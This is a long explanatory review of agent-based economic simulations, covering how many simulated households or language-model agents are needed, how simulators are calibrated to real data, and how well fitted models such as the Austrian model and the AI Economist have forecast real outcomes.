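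The small difference between 200 and 100,000 households is about what chance would produce. In good times, 4% of households are unemployed on average. Among 200 households that means eight, but the number often ranges from about five to eleven, which changes the economy's output. Among 100,000 households, the unemployment rate usually stays between 3.9% and 4.1%, so there is much less random variation that the line cannot predict.

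This is good evidence that 200 households are enough for this model, but the model is an easy case. All households start out alike and affect each other only through the economy's totals, so there are no rare groups or networks to represent. A high R-squared is also easy to reach for something that changes as slowly as capital, and even the untrained households reached 0.945 in bad times.

A larger population also doesn't correct a mistake in the model. Wealth in the simulation was far more equal than in real countries, and the team brought it closer to reality by giving households different returns on their savings, not by adding more households.

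### EconGym's comparison with real households

Mi and colleagues simulated populations of 10 to 100,000 households on their EconGym platform and compared them with the 2022 Survey of Consumer Finances, a US survey of household income and wealth. The simulation used the 2022 US federal income tax, real interest rates and a retirement age of 67. Consumption and working hours rose and then fell with age, as they do in reality.

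Mi and colleagues measured realism with the Wasserstein distance, the average distance one would have to move the simulated values to match the real distribution. As the population grew, this distance fell for consumption, hours of work, age and wealth. They conclude that larger populations make the simulation more realistic.

However, the simulated households had learned their behaviour from the same 2022 survey, and the program took their initial ages and education from survey data. The comparison therefore mainly shows how well a simulation of a given size reproduces the data used to build it.

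Part of the improvement would have appeared without any economic model. Suppose real ages are spread evenly between 20 and 80, and a program draws some at random. With 10 draws, the Wasserstein distance from the real distribution averages about 6 years. With 1,000 draws it is about 0.6 years, and with 100,000 about 0.06. The people in the small sample are just as realistic, but there are too few of them to form a smooth distribution.

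One could separate the two effects by drawing random samples of the same sizes from the survey itself. If 1,000 simulated households are further from the full survey than 1,000 households drawn from it, the extra distance is the simulator's error. If that extra distance shrank as the population grew, it would support the team's conclusion.

Simulating more households also takes more time. On a laptop, one step with 10,000 ageing households took 62 milliseconds, while a step with 100,000 took over five seconds, or 83 times as long. Mi and colleagues therefore recommend using between 100 and 10,000, although they consider millions necessary for simulating a whole economy very realistically. The other team's finding that 200 are enough applies to a different goal, because 200 households can reproduce a simple model but not all the variety in a national survey.

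### Mixed results with language-model agents

Several teams have varied the number of language-model agents. *Eco3S* (Wei, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) simulates the decline of China's Grand Canal and the rebellions that followed. *EconAI* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) builds an economy similar to EconAgent's, but gives the agents more detailed memories and measures each agent's confidence in the economy.

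*Shared Perception, Individual Decisions* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated trading in five Chinese stocks over six days in June 2025. It compared its own system, SUM, with two existing ones, StockAgent and TwinMarket. The tracking error is the typical gap between the simulated and the real stock index, which both started at 1,000 points.

| Simulation | Number of agents | Result |
|---|---|---|
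| Eco3S | 200 and 10,000 | Smaller fluctuations, but also a different course of events |
| EconAgent | 100 and 300 | Little change in inflation and other indicators |
| EconAI | 100 and 300 | Little change in inflation and other indicators |
| StockAgent | 50, 100 and 500 | Tracking errors of 35.8, 34.4 and 32.0 |
| TwinMarket | 50, 100 and 500 | Tracking errors of 31.0, 30.7 and 34.6 |
| SUM | 50, 100, 500 and 1,000 | Tracking errors of 24.9, 27.2, 22.2 and 33.0 |

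The results for EconAgent and EconAI are reassuring but not very informative. Increasing the number of agents from 100 to 300 reduces the individual variation left in an average from 10% to about 6%, a difference that would be hard to see in a chart of inflation. The comparison also doesn't show whether 100 agents are enough to study a small group such as top earners.

In Eco3S, the simulation with 10,000 agents ended earlier than the smaller one, and its pattern of rebellion changed abruptly in 1657. Wei and colleagues explain that the canal had closed and people who depended on it had moved away, which left fewer potential rebels. They consider the larger simulation more reliable, but they compared the two sizes without a statistical test.

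Population size alone may not explain the different course of events. The basic cost of transport in Eco3S rises in proportion to the number of people. If the government's budget or the number of jobs doesn't rise at the same rate, adding agents also changes the economy they live in. MARL-BC avoids this problem because it calculates capital and output per household.

The number of agents can also be misleading. Wei and colleagues used 2,000 agents in their main simulations but, to save time and money, gave each one only a 5% chance of responding at each step. The language model therefore produced responses for an average of about 100 agents per step.

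In the stock market simulations, adding traders did not consistently reduce the tracking error. Cao and colleagues ran each combination only once, so chance could explain many of the differences, including the poor result for SUM with 1,000 traders. The increase in computing was much clearer, as StockAgent and TwinMarket processed about ten times as much text with 500 traders as with 50.

SUM avoids this increase by interpreting the news separately from deciding what to trade. The language model reads the news once for each of three types of investor. A formula then calculates each trader's orders from this reading and the trader's own holdings, attitude to risk and random errors. SUM therefore processed about as much text with 1,000 traders as with 50. The drawback is similar to that of a shared neural network, because investors of the same type can differ only in ways the modeller has written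 into the formula.

### More agents or better agents

A larger population reduces random errors, but not errors that all agents have in common. If agents are wrong by b on average and vary independently around that average with a standard deviation of σ, the typical error of a simulated average is

√(b² + σ²/N)

Suppose simulated workers work two hours a week too much on average, and their individual hours have a standard deviation of ten. The typical error in average hours is 5.4 with four agents, 2.2 with 100 and 2.0 with 10,000. If the 100 agents worked only one hour too much on average, the error would fall to 1.4, a much larger improvement than increasing their number to 10,000.

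Language-model agents are especially likely to share errors, because a single model often makes the decisions for all of them. *S2-MAS* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated 12 million households deciding whether to borrow for a large purchase. Each household made one choice under each of two sets of conditions, and the program calculated the household's finances for the following year. The experiment took about four hours on 14 graphics processors. However, decision rules from the same project predicted real households' spending only slightly better than fully rational agents did. The simulated households also didn't affect one another, so the simulation could not show how their borrowing would change prices or wages.

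Many agents are necessary when the question concerns a small part of the population. A modeller studying how the top 0.1% respond to a wealth tax would need 100,000 randomly chosen agents to get about 100 from this group. Including extra rich agents and giving each a smaller weight in the totals would take less computation. Large populations also help when the outcome depends on who has contact with whom, as when tax evasion spreads through a town, or when a market has so many buyers that none can influence the price.

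Making agents more realistic matters more than adding agents for finding out how much people would reduce their hours after a tax rise, whether they would notice the rise at all, or how they would react to a tax that nobody has tried. A few hundred agents may be enough if the modeller needs averages, but they have to respond realistically.

A modeller can check whether a population is large enough by doubling it several times while keeping budgets, jobs and materials per person the same. If the results change no more than they do between repeated runs of the same size, adding agents is unlikely to help, and the time is better spent collecting data about how people behave.

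## How a simulator is fitted to real data

A simulated economy contains numbers that a modeller can't look up, such as how unpleasant people find work or how much they resent having less than others. Calibration means choosing these numbers, called parameters, so that the simulator's output matches observed data.

Standard statistical methods rely on the likelihood, which is the probability that a model with given parameters would produce exactly the observed data. This is easy to calculate for a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6, which gives three heads in a row with probability 0.6³, or 0.216. It is much harder for a simulated economy, because an enormous number of different sequences of hirings and dismissals could produce the same unemployment figures, and the modeller would have to add up the probabilities of all of them.

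Modellers therefore run the simulator with many candidate parameters and look for those that minimise the difference between the simulated and observed data. *Black-box Bayesian inference for economic agent-based models* (Dyer, Cannon and colleagues, 2022) describes this as perhaps the most common approach.

### The method of simulated moments

One version, the method of simulated moments, compares a short list of statistics, which economists call moments. It chooses the parameters θ (theta) that minimise

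distance(θ) = (m − s(θ))′ W (m − s(θ))

- m is the list of observed statistics, for example average hours of work and the Gini index of income.
- s(θ) is the same list calculated from one or more simulations with the parameters θ.
- m − s(θ) is therefore the list of gaps between reality and the simulation. The prime turns this column of gaps into a row, so that the multiplication gives a single number.
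- W is a table of weights that determines how much each gap counts.

In the simplest case, each statistic has its own weight, and the distance is the weighted sum of the squared gaps. Suppose that in the real data people work 38 hours a week on average and the Gini index is 0.45, while the simulation gives 40 hours and 0.42. The squared gaps are 4 and 0.0009. Without weights, inequality would have almost no effect on the search, just because the Gini index is a small number.

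The usual solution is to give more weight to precisely measured statistics. If the standard errors are 0.5 for hours and 0.01 for inequality, dividing each squared gap by its squared standard error gives 16 and 9, a total distance of 25. The full table W can also allow for statistics that move together, such as hours and output, so the same error doesn't count twice.

The fitted parameters depend on which statistics the modeller includes. A statistic can help determine a parameter only if it changes when the parameter changes. Some modellers avoid choosing statistics by comparing whole distributions or the patterns in a series over time.

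### Which data could fill which gap

A modeller can set some parts of a simulation directly, without any search. For example, Chopra (2025), in *Large Population Models*, describes a simulation of New York with 8.4 million agents whose ages, incomes and occupations come from a census survey. Preferences and habits don't appear in a census, so the modeller has to infer them from what people do. Each gap in the AI Economist calls for a different kind of data:

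| Missing piece | Useful data | What the data can show | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human responses to taxes | Tax records, including bunching at kinks | How strongly reported income responds to tax rates | Whether people work less or only report less |
| Social preferences | Experimental games | How much money people give up to reduce inequality | Whether they act the same way at work |
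| Influence between people | Randomised letters from tax agencies | How far one household's letter affects its neighbours | Influence among colleagues or friends |
| Wages | Records that link workers to employers | How much pay depends on the employer | How much each worker produces |
| Distributions of income, wealth and hours | Household surveys | How unequal households are | The very rich, whom surveys often miss |
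| Economy-wide totals | National accounts | Total output, consumption and tax revenue | Who earns, spends and pays |

Modellers often borrow parameters from earlier research. Dwarakanath and colleagues did this for ABIDES-Economist, and used figures such as the US minimum and median wage to decide which choices agents could make. They explain that no suitable public data exist for individual agents.

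Borrowing a parameter from another model is quick, but the value may be wrong for the new one. Studies that ignored inattention often found that hours of work barely respond to taxes. If a modeller takes an elasticity from such a study and then adds inattentive agents, the simulation counts inattention twice and the agents respond too little.

### Grid search

The simplest search method is to run the simulator several times at each combination of evenly spaced parameter values and choose the combination with the smallest average distance from the real data. The runs don't depend on one another, so many computers can share the work. The modeller can also see how the fit changes over the whole range of values.

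The time needed for the search grows very quickly with the number of parameters. Testing 11 values of each parameter requires 11 settings for one parameter, 121 for two and 161,051 for five. If the search takes two hours for one parameter, it would take more than three years for five. Simulations with learning agents take especially long to fit, because the agents have to learn again whenever a parameter changes.

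A simulator also gives different results each time it runs, so with too few runs, a setting may look best only by chance. In *Statistical Model Checking of the Keynes+Schumpeter Model*, Blando, Fagiolo and colleagues (2026) repeatedly simulated an economy of innovating firms, banks and workers until the results reached a precision chosen in advance. This took between about 1,450 and 14,000 runs on average, depending on the parameter and the outcome, whereas exploratory studies often use 50 or 100.

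### Surrogate models

A surrogate is a fast statistical model that predicts how well the simulator would fit at settings nobody has tried. Habtemariam and Lee (2026), in *Machine Learning–Assisted Calibration of Agent-Based Models*, use one as follows:

1. They run the simulator at 50 random settings and record each distance from the data.
2. They train the surrogate to predict the distance from the parameters.
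3. A search algorithm proposes 50 new settings, and the surrogate ranks them.
4. They run the simulator only at the 25 most promising settings, add the results to the surrogate's training data, and repeat from step 2.

After 50 rounds they have tried 1,275 settings in the simulator instead of 2,500. It is important to keep running the simulator, because a search that relies on the surrogate alone can settle on a setting that looks good only because the surrogate's prediction for it is wrong.

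Habtemariam and Lee compared 48 combinations of search algorithm, surrogate and distance measure on two models, an asset market with four unknown parameters and a growing economy with seven. The "observed" data came from the models themselves, so the correct parameters were known. In the asset market, the best combination with a surrogate had a 20% smaller error than the best one without, and took 32% less time. In the growth model, the error was 64% smaller and the time 61% shorter.

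The savings in time are convincing, because every surrogate saved significant time with both search algorithms in the asset market and with one of the two in the growth model. The gains in accuracy are unconvincing, because no surrogate changed accuracy significantly in the growth model, and the only significant changes in the asset market were for the worse. The comparison also favours surrogates, since the best result with a surrogate comes from 40 combinations and the best without one comes from only eight. Even the best combination in the asset market had errors between 0.09 and 0.50 in its five runs.

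The error in the growth model is also hard to interpret because it averages over parameters with very different scales. The initial number of firms can range from 10 to 100, while most other parameters lie between 0 and 2. The winning combination's error of 2.39 could come entirely from missing the true number of 50 firms by about six, so it is a poor measure of how accurately the other parameters were estimated.

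A modeller can't rely on one method for every model. Comparing whole distributions worked poorly in the asset market but gave the best result in the growth model. One surrogate in the asset market predicted distances less accurately than guessing the average every time, yet it helped to produce the second-smallest error. The search used only the surrogate's ranking of the settings, which was evidently accurate enough.

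### Simulation-based Bayesian inference

Modellers usually use grid search and surrogates to find one best setting, although very different settings may fit almost equally well. Bayesian inference instead gives a probability for every setting. The modeller starts with a prior, which describes how plausible each setting seems before the data are seen, and updates it with the data to get a posterior.

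The simplest way to do this with a simulator is to draw settings at random from the prior, run the simulator with each one, and keep the settings whose output is close to the data. The settings that remain approximate the posterior. According to Dyer and colleagues, Bayesian methods that run a new simulation for every setting typically need at least a few hundred thousand runs, and must repeat them all for a new dataset.

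Neural posterior estimation reduces this cost by letting a neural network learn from all the runs together:

1. The modeller draws many settings θ from the prior.
2. The simulator produces a dataset x for each setting.
3. The network learns to estimate q(θ | x), the probability of each setting given a dataset. Training maximises the sum of log q(θ | x) over all the simulated pairs, so the network scores well if it gives a high probability to the settings that really produced the data.
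4. The modeller feeds in the observed data and receives a posterior, without running the simulator again.

*Neural Network-Based Parameter Estimation of a Labour Market Agent-Based Model* (Lopes Alves, Dyer and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to a simulation of 464 US occupations. The team took the size of each occupation and the movement of workers between occupations from a government survey. They used the method to estimate three parameters: how often workers lose their jobs, how often vacancies open, and how likely workers are to stay in their occupation. The team had generated the target data with the same model, so they knew the correct values, and the posterior gave those values high probability.

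In a smaller test with ten occupations, the team also compared two ways of summarising the data. The posterior was more concentrated around the correct values when a network learned the summary than when the team used ten standard statistics, such as the mean and variance.

A trained network may become inaccurate if the simulator changes, for example to reflect a tax reform. *Adapting Neural Posterior Estimators for Simulation-Based Inference in Agent-Based Models* (Zhang, Li and Tang, 2026) tested four ways to adapt a network using a limited number of new simulations. Some reduced the computation needed for adaptation in some settings, but none was consistently the most accurate.

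A mistake in the simulator itself is more serious. Quera-Bofarull, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models*, point out that any simulation of a complex system is wrong to some extent, which can make Bayesian inference overconfident. A narrow posterior shows that few settings of this model fit the data, but a different model might fit just as well.

### Gradients through the simulator

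A search needs fewer runs if the modeller knows which way to change each parameter. The gradient shows this by measuring how much the distance changes when each parameter changes slightly. Automatic differentiation, which is also used to train neural networks, calculates gradients by following the effect of a small change through every step of a program.

The many all-or-nothing decisions in economic simulations make this difficult. If a worker chooses between two firms, a tiny rise in one firm's pay usually changes nothing, but at some point it makes the worker switch. Quera-Bofarull and colleagues keep the sudden switch in the simulation but replace it with a gradual one when they calculate the gradient. They use the formula for noisy choice introduced earlier, so the probability of choosing a firm rises smoothly with its pay.

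Calibration with gradients worked about as well as a strong gradient-free method on two models, one of how firms form and one of a society that gathers sugar. On a third model, of an epidemic with nine parameters, it recovered the correct values, while the other method got several wrong.

Gradients can be very inaccurate in sparse networks. When each person in the simulated epidemic was in contact with only 0.5% of the others, one way of smoothing produced gradients that were wrong by orders of magnitude, and another produced gradients that were far too small. Only a method without smoothing remained accurate, and it took ten times as much computation. A model of tax evasion spreading between a few friends could have the same problem.

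*Some challenges of calibrating differentiable agent-based models* (Quera-Bofarull, Dyer and colleagues, 2023) shows that long simulations cause further trouble. In an asset market, each price depends on earlier prices, so a parameter affects the hundredth price through all the prices before it. The resulting gradients were so noisy that searching with them worked no better than a method without gradients. Ignoring the effects through earlier prices made the gradients slightly wrong but much steadier, which greatly improved the search.

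Memory can be another obstacle. The most common way to calculate gradients stores every step of the simulation and then works backwards. For an epidemic among England's 53 million people over 300 time steps, this would take 5 terabytes of memory. Calculating the gradients while the simulation runs would take only 18 gigabytes, but requires a separate run for each parameter. The team used this second method to calibrate 11 parameters in a simulation of 8.1 million Londoners, which took about 3,000 runs.

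This is far fewer than the hundreds of thousands of runs that older Bayesian methods need, but the figures come from different models, so they don't prove that gradient methods generally need the least computation. Like the tests of surrogates and of the labour market model, these calibrations used data generated by the simulator itself. Such data are useful for checking a search method because the correct parameters are known. However, they also guarantee that some setting of the model is exactly right, which may not be true with real data.

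### Calibrating the distribution of wealth

Montagnani and colleagues used a grid search to bring JaxMARL-BC closer to real data. They started from the Krusell-Smith economy, in which households differ only in their luck in finding work. Its wealth Gini was 0.20, compared with 0.6 to 0.8 in most advanced economies.

The team then gave each household its own return on capital. Household i earns the normal return, before wear and tear on its capital, multiplied by

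κ_i = exp(σz_i − σ²/2)

Here z_i is a random draw from a standard bell curve, and σ (sigma) sets how much returns differ between households. The term σ²/2 keeps the average of κ (kappa) at 1. If σ is 0, every household earns the same return. If σ is 0.4, a household with a z_i of 1 has a κ of 1.38, and one with a z_i of −1 has a κ of 0.62. Each household keeps its κ permanently, so the effects of these differences build up over time.

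The team tried 11 values of σ, from 0 to 0.5 in steps of 0.05. At each value it trained an economy of 200 households ten times with different random numbers, for 110 runs in total. The search took about two hours, whereas the original program would have needed more than a month.

The wealth Gini rose from 0.20 with no spread in returns (σ = 0) to 0.72 at σ = 0.4, and then levelled off. The poorest 80% of households owned 70% of all capital when returns were equal, but less than 20% when σ was 0.5. The team concludes that a spread of about 0.4 to 0.5 suits the model. It also found the resulting returns plausible, with most households earning less than the average and a few earning more than 15%.

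The search shows that differences in returns can produce realistic wealth inequality in this model, but it measures those differences less well. It can't distinguish 0.4 from 0.5, because the Gini hardly changes between them. The Gini also varied by about 0.05 around its average across the ten runs at 0.4. The target was a range covering many countries, so the team did not fit the model to any particular economy.

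### Why the fit does not identify the cause

Real wealth is unequal for many reasons, but this simulation leaves most of them out. All employed households earn the same wage, all are equally patient, and nobody inherits anything. The spread in returns therefore has to account for almost all of the inequality, including any part that in reality comes from differences in pay, patience or inheritance.

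Differences in patience alone can have a similar effect. In their 1998 paper, Krusell and Smith also tried a version of their model in which households differed slightly in patience but earned the same returns, and its wealth Gini was about 0.8. A modeller who knew only the Gini could not tell whether it came from differences in patience or in returns.

The arithmetic for a single household shows why the two are so hard to separate. Suppose a household lives on its wealth, has no wage, and gets utility from the logarithm of its spending, as in JaxMARL-BC. Its best plan is to keep a fraction δ of its wealth each year and spend the rest, where δ is its yearly discount factor. If it earns a return r, its wealth grows each year by a factor of

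δ × (1 + r)

A household with δ = 0.95 and a return of 8% therefore has a growth factor of 1.026. So does a more patient household with δ = 0.977 and a return of 5%. Both would have about 2.16 times their original wealth after 30 years, so no one could tell them apart using data on wealth alone.

A tax would affect the two households very differently. If the government took 30% of all returns, the first household would keep a return of 5.6% and the second 3.5%. After 30 years, the first would have only 1.10 times its original wealth and the second 1.40 times. Two simulators could therefore fit the same wealth data perfectly but predict different effects from a tax on capital income.

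Earnings risk and inheritance can also produce a high Gini. If pay is uncertain, people save as a precaution, and those with a run of good years accumulate much more than those with a run of bad ones. Inheritance passes differences in wealth from one generation to the next, even if the heirs are no more patient and no better at investing than anyone else.

To separate these explanations, a modeller needs data on something other than the final distribution:

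| Explanation | What to look for | Useful data |
|---|---|---|
| Different returns | The same people earn high returns year after year | Tax or bank records that follow people's assets and the income from them |
| Different patience | People with similar incomes and returns save different shares | Surveys that follow income, spending and wealth |
| Earnings risk | Wealth reflects past earnings, and people with uncertain pay save more | Long earnings histories |
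| Inheritance | Wealth jumps when people receive gifts or bequests | Estate records that link parents and children |

In the example above, data on spending would distinguish the two households, because the impatient one spends 5% of its wealth each year and the patient one only 2.3%.

The explanations can overlap, which makes real data harder to interpret. Patient people may choose investments with higher returns, and rich people may earn more because they can afford better advice. High returns are then partly a result of wealth as well as a cause of it. A modeller would need to check whether people's returns rise after they receive money for an unrelated reason, such as a lottery win.

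The JaxMARL-BC calibration would be better if it set σ from records of what households earn on their assets and left the Gini out of the search. The Gini could then serve as a test. If the simulation produced a Gini of only 0.5 where the real figure was 0.7, the modeller would know that something other than returns was missing.

### Why behavioural parameters make calibration harder

JaxMARL-BC had one parameter to fit and one main statistic to match. A more human simulation might also include present bias, inattention to taxes, noise in people's choices and two kinds of inequity aversion. With six parameters and only a Gini index to match, infinitely many settings would usually fit equally well. For example, a wider spread in returns, which raises inequality, could offset more present bias, which can change how much people save.

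Adding statistics helps only if different parameters affect them differently. For example, data on hours worked alone can't distinguish a dislike of being ahead of others from a stronger dislike of work, but data from an experimental game could.

Economy-wide totals may be especially uninformative about behaviour. When Blando and colleagues varied 12 parameters one at a time, those for government policy, credit and the structure of the economy had the strongest effects. Several parameters for how firms forecast demand had much weaker effects. If changing a forecasting rule barely affects unemployment or growth, a modeller can't infer the rule from these totals.

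A behaviour's weak effect is harmless if the modeller only wants to reproduce unemployment, but it matters if a new policy strengthens that effect. For example, inattention may have little effect while tax rates are stable but a large one when the government introduces an unfamiliar tax credit.

One remedy is to measure some parameters separately and keep them fixed during the search. The modeller could take inequity aversion from experimental games and employer pay premiums from linked records, then fit only the dislike of work to data on hours worked. This makes the search much easier, but any error in the fixed parameters will distort the fitted one. For example, if laboratory games exaggerate how much people care about inequality at work, the fitted dislike of work will be wrong too.

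Another remedy is to keep every set of parameters that fits the data reasonably well and simulate the policy with each of them. Chopra notes that estimates of uncertainty are essential because several sets may be compatible with the data. If a tax raises revenue under every set, the modeller doesn't need to know which one is correct. If it raises revenue when people differ in patience but not when they differ in returns, the next step is to collect data on saving and returns, because fitting the same wealth data more closely won't show which set is correct.

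## What fitted simulators have predicted, and what that proves

A simulator can fit its calibration data and still predict badly, so modellers test its predictions against held-out data, usually from later years. According to *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (2024), economic agent-based models have only in the last few years moved from reproducing general patterns to forecasting particular economies. Some of these forecasts are as accurate as those of standard models. But a simulator that forecasts output well may still fail to predict how people will react to a new tax.

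### Austria with millions of agents

*Economic forecasting with an agent-based model* (Poledna, Miess and colleagues, 2023) presented the first agent-based model that could compete with standard models at forecasting held-out data for a whole economy. The model simulates Austria with 8.8 million agents, about as many as the country has inhabitants. Its data come from national accounts, the census, government statistics and input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other.

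The simulation starts with the same GDP and the same industry sizes as the real economy, and then runs forward one quarter at a time. Firms combine workers, equipment and materials in fixed proportions, and the central bank sets interest rates by a formula. Households and firms forecast growth and inflation with a simple rule:

next value = a + b × current value

The team re-estimates a and b every quarter. The results also depend on chance, such as which buyer meets which seller, so they ran the simulation 500 times.

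The team's agent-based model produced forecasts that were competitive with those of two standard types of model. The first, a vector autoregression, is a statistical model that predicts several economy-wide series from their past values. Many central banks use the second, a dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model, which assumes that households and firms plan ahead as well as possible. But a vector autoregression contains no households or firms, so matching its accuracy is no evidence that the agents in the agent-based model behave realistically.

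In *BeforeIT.jl*, Meligrana, Devetak and colleagues (2025) present a free version of the model that runs up to 43 times as fast as the original and can simulate any of the 27 EU countries. They tested a variant in which agents forecast growth rates instead of levels, starting a new forecast in every quarter from 2010 to 2019. They compared it with an autoregression, which predicts each series only from its own past. One year ahead, the agent-based model predicted investment notably better in several countries, including the Netherlands and Bulgaria, but in many countries the autoregression tended to do better for GDP and inflation. The success in Austria may therefore not carry over to other countries, although this test used a variant of the original model.

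### A forecast from a single table

Jaraiz (2026), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone*, investigated how much of this detail a forecast needs. His simulation has only about 2,000 workers, who form roughly 340 firms in 64 industries. It needs just one input-output table, the size of the workforce and the normal unemployment rate. The agents follow the same rules in every country. For example, a worker who notices unmet demand may start a firm, and a firm closes when its wealth falls below zero. Once the simulated economy settles into the pattern of one year's table, it runs for another 12 months, and its growth over those months is the forecast for the following year.

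Jaraiz forecast Austrian growth for 2011 to 2019 and compared the results with other forecasts:

| Forecast | Average error, all nine years | Average error, five "normal" years |
|---|---|---|
| Poledna and colleagues | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| International Monetary Fund (IMF) | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| 2% growth every year | about 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Jaraiz | 1.22 | 0.42 |

*Errors in percentage points of growth. The nine-year figure for constant growth is calculated from Jaraiz's other results.*

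The "normal" years leave out 2012 to 2015, when the euro crisis held growth between 0 and 1.1% and the model predicted 2.5 to 3.2%. Jaraiz argues that the model predicts what the economy would do without such shocks. But a forecaster doesn't know in advance which years will be normal, so the nine-year figures are the fairer test. Over those nine years, the model did worse than assuming 2% growth every year. Even in the normal years, it did only slightly better than a constant forecast equal to its own average of 2.57%, which would have missed by 0.49 points.

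The model by Poledna and colleagues has the smallest error over all nine years, but its forecasts were conditional. They took the future path of some variables as given, an advantage the IMF did not have.

Jaraiz's results for larger countries were much worse. His forecasts for Germany were too high in all nine years, by 3.7 points on average. For France, the model predicted growth of 11.7% in 2017 and a fall of 9.9% in 2018, while the economy grew by about 2% in both years. The model did better on the pandemic in Austria, where Jaraiz entered the effects of the lockdowns industry by industry. It produced a fall in GDP of 4.6% in the first year, when the actual fall was 6.6%. But it then predicted a rebound of 13.5%, almost three times the real one.

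Jaraiz's model and the much more detailed one both forecast Austria well, so he concludes that the accuracy comes mainly from the input-output table rather than the agents' behaviour. His nine-year results are too weak to establish this. But if he is right, an accurate GDP forecast is hardly any evidence that the agents behave realistically, because agents with quite different rules would produce a similar forecast. This would fit the finding by Blando and colleagues that firms' forecasting rules have little effect on economy-wide totals.

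### The AI Economist in the pandemic

The Salesforce team fitted a simulator to real data too. *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2021) applied the AI Economist's two-level learning to the COVID-19 pandemic in the United States. The agents are the governments of the 50 states and Washington DC, which choose how strict their restrictions are. The planner is the federal government, which chooses how much to pay people directly. All of them are rewarded for keeping deaths low and economic output high. Ordinary people make no decisions in this model, so their behaviour appears only in the fitted equations.

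| Part of the model | Estimated from data | Assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Infections | How restrictions change transmission in each state after 29 days | 2% of infected people die, nobody catches the virus twice, and it never crosses a state border |
| Vaccination | The approximate national pace | Vaccines give complete protection |
| Unemployment | How it responds to past tightening and loosening in each state | Only restrictions change it |
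| Output | Output per worker, from GDP in 2019 | A tenth of infected people cannot work |
| Governments | The weight each gives to health, from its actual policy | They pursue their goals rationally |

The team used data up to November 2020 to estimate the equations and data from December to choose technical settings. Given the restrictions that states actually imposed, the simulation accounted for 80% of the variation in unemployment and 39% of the variation in deaths in 2020. For the first four months of 2021, which the team had held out, it accounted for 54% and 35%. The model therefore had some ability to predict unemployment, but it left most of the variation in deaths unexplained even in the year used for calibration.

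The learned policies started with stricter rules and relaxed them sooner. In the simulation, they led to considerably fewer deaths, somewhat higher average unemployment and 4.7% higher welfare by the federal government's measure. Most of this advantage remained when the team made the effects of restrictions stronger or weaker. This check covers errors in the estimated numbers, but not effects the model leaves out.

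The simulation leaves out fatigue. A given level of restrictions always has the same impact, whereas real people may stop complying after months of lockdown. The team also had no data on what would have happened under other policies. If people avoid restaurants when infections rise, whatever the rules are, the estimated effect of restrictions may include the effect of people's own caution. The learned policies relied on these equations in situations that had never occurred.

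For these reasons, Trott and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and do not endorse using the policies in practice. Salesforce's *Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design using the AI Economist* adds that the data may hide harm to vulnerable groups. The company commissioned a human-rights assessment before the release. The assessors warned that a simulation's "veneer of precision and objectivity" could lead people to follow its recommendations without checking them. Salesforce therefore left interactive controls out of the public website and required users to say why they wanted the code.

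Farmer and his co-authors used another pandemic model to make a prediction before the outcome was known. They first estimated how many workers and customers each British industry would lose. In their simulation, an industry produced as much as before unless it ran short of workers, customers or essential supplies. Industry experts had judged which supplies were essential, so a steel mill could do without management consultants but not without iron. On 8 May 2020, the team predicted that second-quarter GDP would be down 21.5%. The final figure was 22.1%.

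This is an impressive forecast of an event with no modern precedent, and the team gave it to the government in time to influence policy. But Farmer points out that the model hardly counts as agent-based, because no agents in it make decisions. The forecast is good evidence for the way the team modelled supply chains, but it is no evidence of how people respond to incentives.

### Copying households from a survey

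The economic world model that Mi and colleagues published in November 2026 does contain household decisions. They built it in four steps:

1. They trained neural networks on the US Consumer Expenditure Survey, which interviews the same households several times. The networks receive a household's characteristics, its earlier spending or hours of work, and some of what has changed since. They predict how its spending or hours will change.
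2. They placed these households in a simulated economy with firms, a bank and a government that follows actual US policy.
3. They searched for the remaining parameters that best reproduced economy-wide totals for 2015 to 2019, such as output, consumption and wages.
4. They tested the households on interviews from 2020 to 2024 and the whole economy on totals from 2020 to 2025.

To compare a simulated distribution with a real one, the team divided both into the same ranges, took the smaller of the simulated and observed shares in each range, and added these up. A perfect match gives 100%.

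| Test on 2020–2024 interviews | Consumption | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of simulated and observed levels | 94.9% | 78.0% |
| Overlap of simulated and observed changes | 90.9% | 73.3% |
| Error for an individual household's level | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| The same error if every household changed by the average amount | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Error for an individual household's change | 0.88 | 0.94 |
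| Share of the variance in changes explained | 22% | 11% |

*Errors are in standard deviations of the quantity predicted. The fourth and sixth rows are calculated from the team's other results.*

A forecast that gave every household the average change would have an error of one standard deviation and explain none of the variance. The network's error of 0.88 standard deviations leaves about 78% of the variance (0.88²) unexplained, so it explains about 22%. For hours, an error of 0.94 leaves about 89% unexplained.

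The levels look much better because the network starts from what the household did before. A family that reported spending $60,000 at one interview will probably report a similar amount at the next. Adding the average change to everyone's earlier figure would therefore have been almost as accurate as the network, especially for hours. This starting point also raises the 94.9% overlap. As with language-model agents, a match between groups can hide large errors for individuals.

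Some of the errors in individual changes are unavoidable. A household may spend more because its car broke down, which no model could predict from the survey. These errors matter little for a tax simulation if they cancel out across households. The systematic errors are more worrying. In the survey, 24.1% of people reported no hours of work, but the network produced zero hours for only about 7.0%. One likely reason is that training penalises large errors heavily. If someone is equally likely to work 2,000 hours a year or none, predicting part-time work of 1,000 hours avoids the largest possible error, even though it matches neither outcome.

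A tax designer particularly needs a simulation to represent non-workers, because Chetty's review found that taxes clearly affect whether people work at all. The simulated households also reacted too strongly to losing income. When income fell, median consumption dropped by about 3% in the survey and by about 7.5% in the simulation. The simulation could therefore greatly overstate how much a tax rise would reduce spending.

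### From households to the whole economy

The search for the remaining parameters reduced the loss, a measure of the gap between simulated and observed totals, by 45.1%. This overstates the improvement, because the search could favour parameters that happened to suit the three sequences of random numbers it used. With new random numbers for the same years, the reduction was 33.0%. Calibration also helped in the test years, which the search had never used, but the reduction was only 16.8% and the remaining loss was almost three times as large as in 2015 to 2019.

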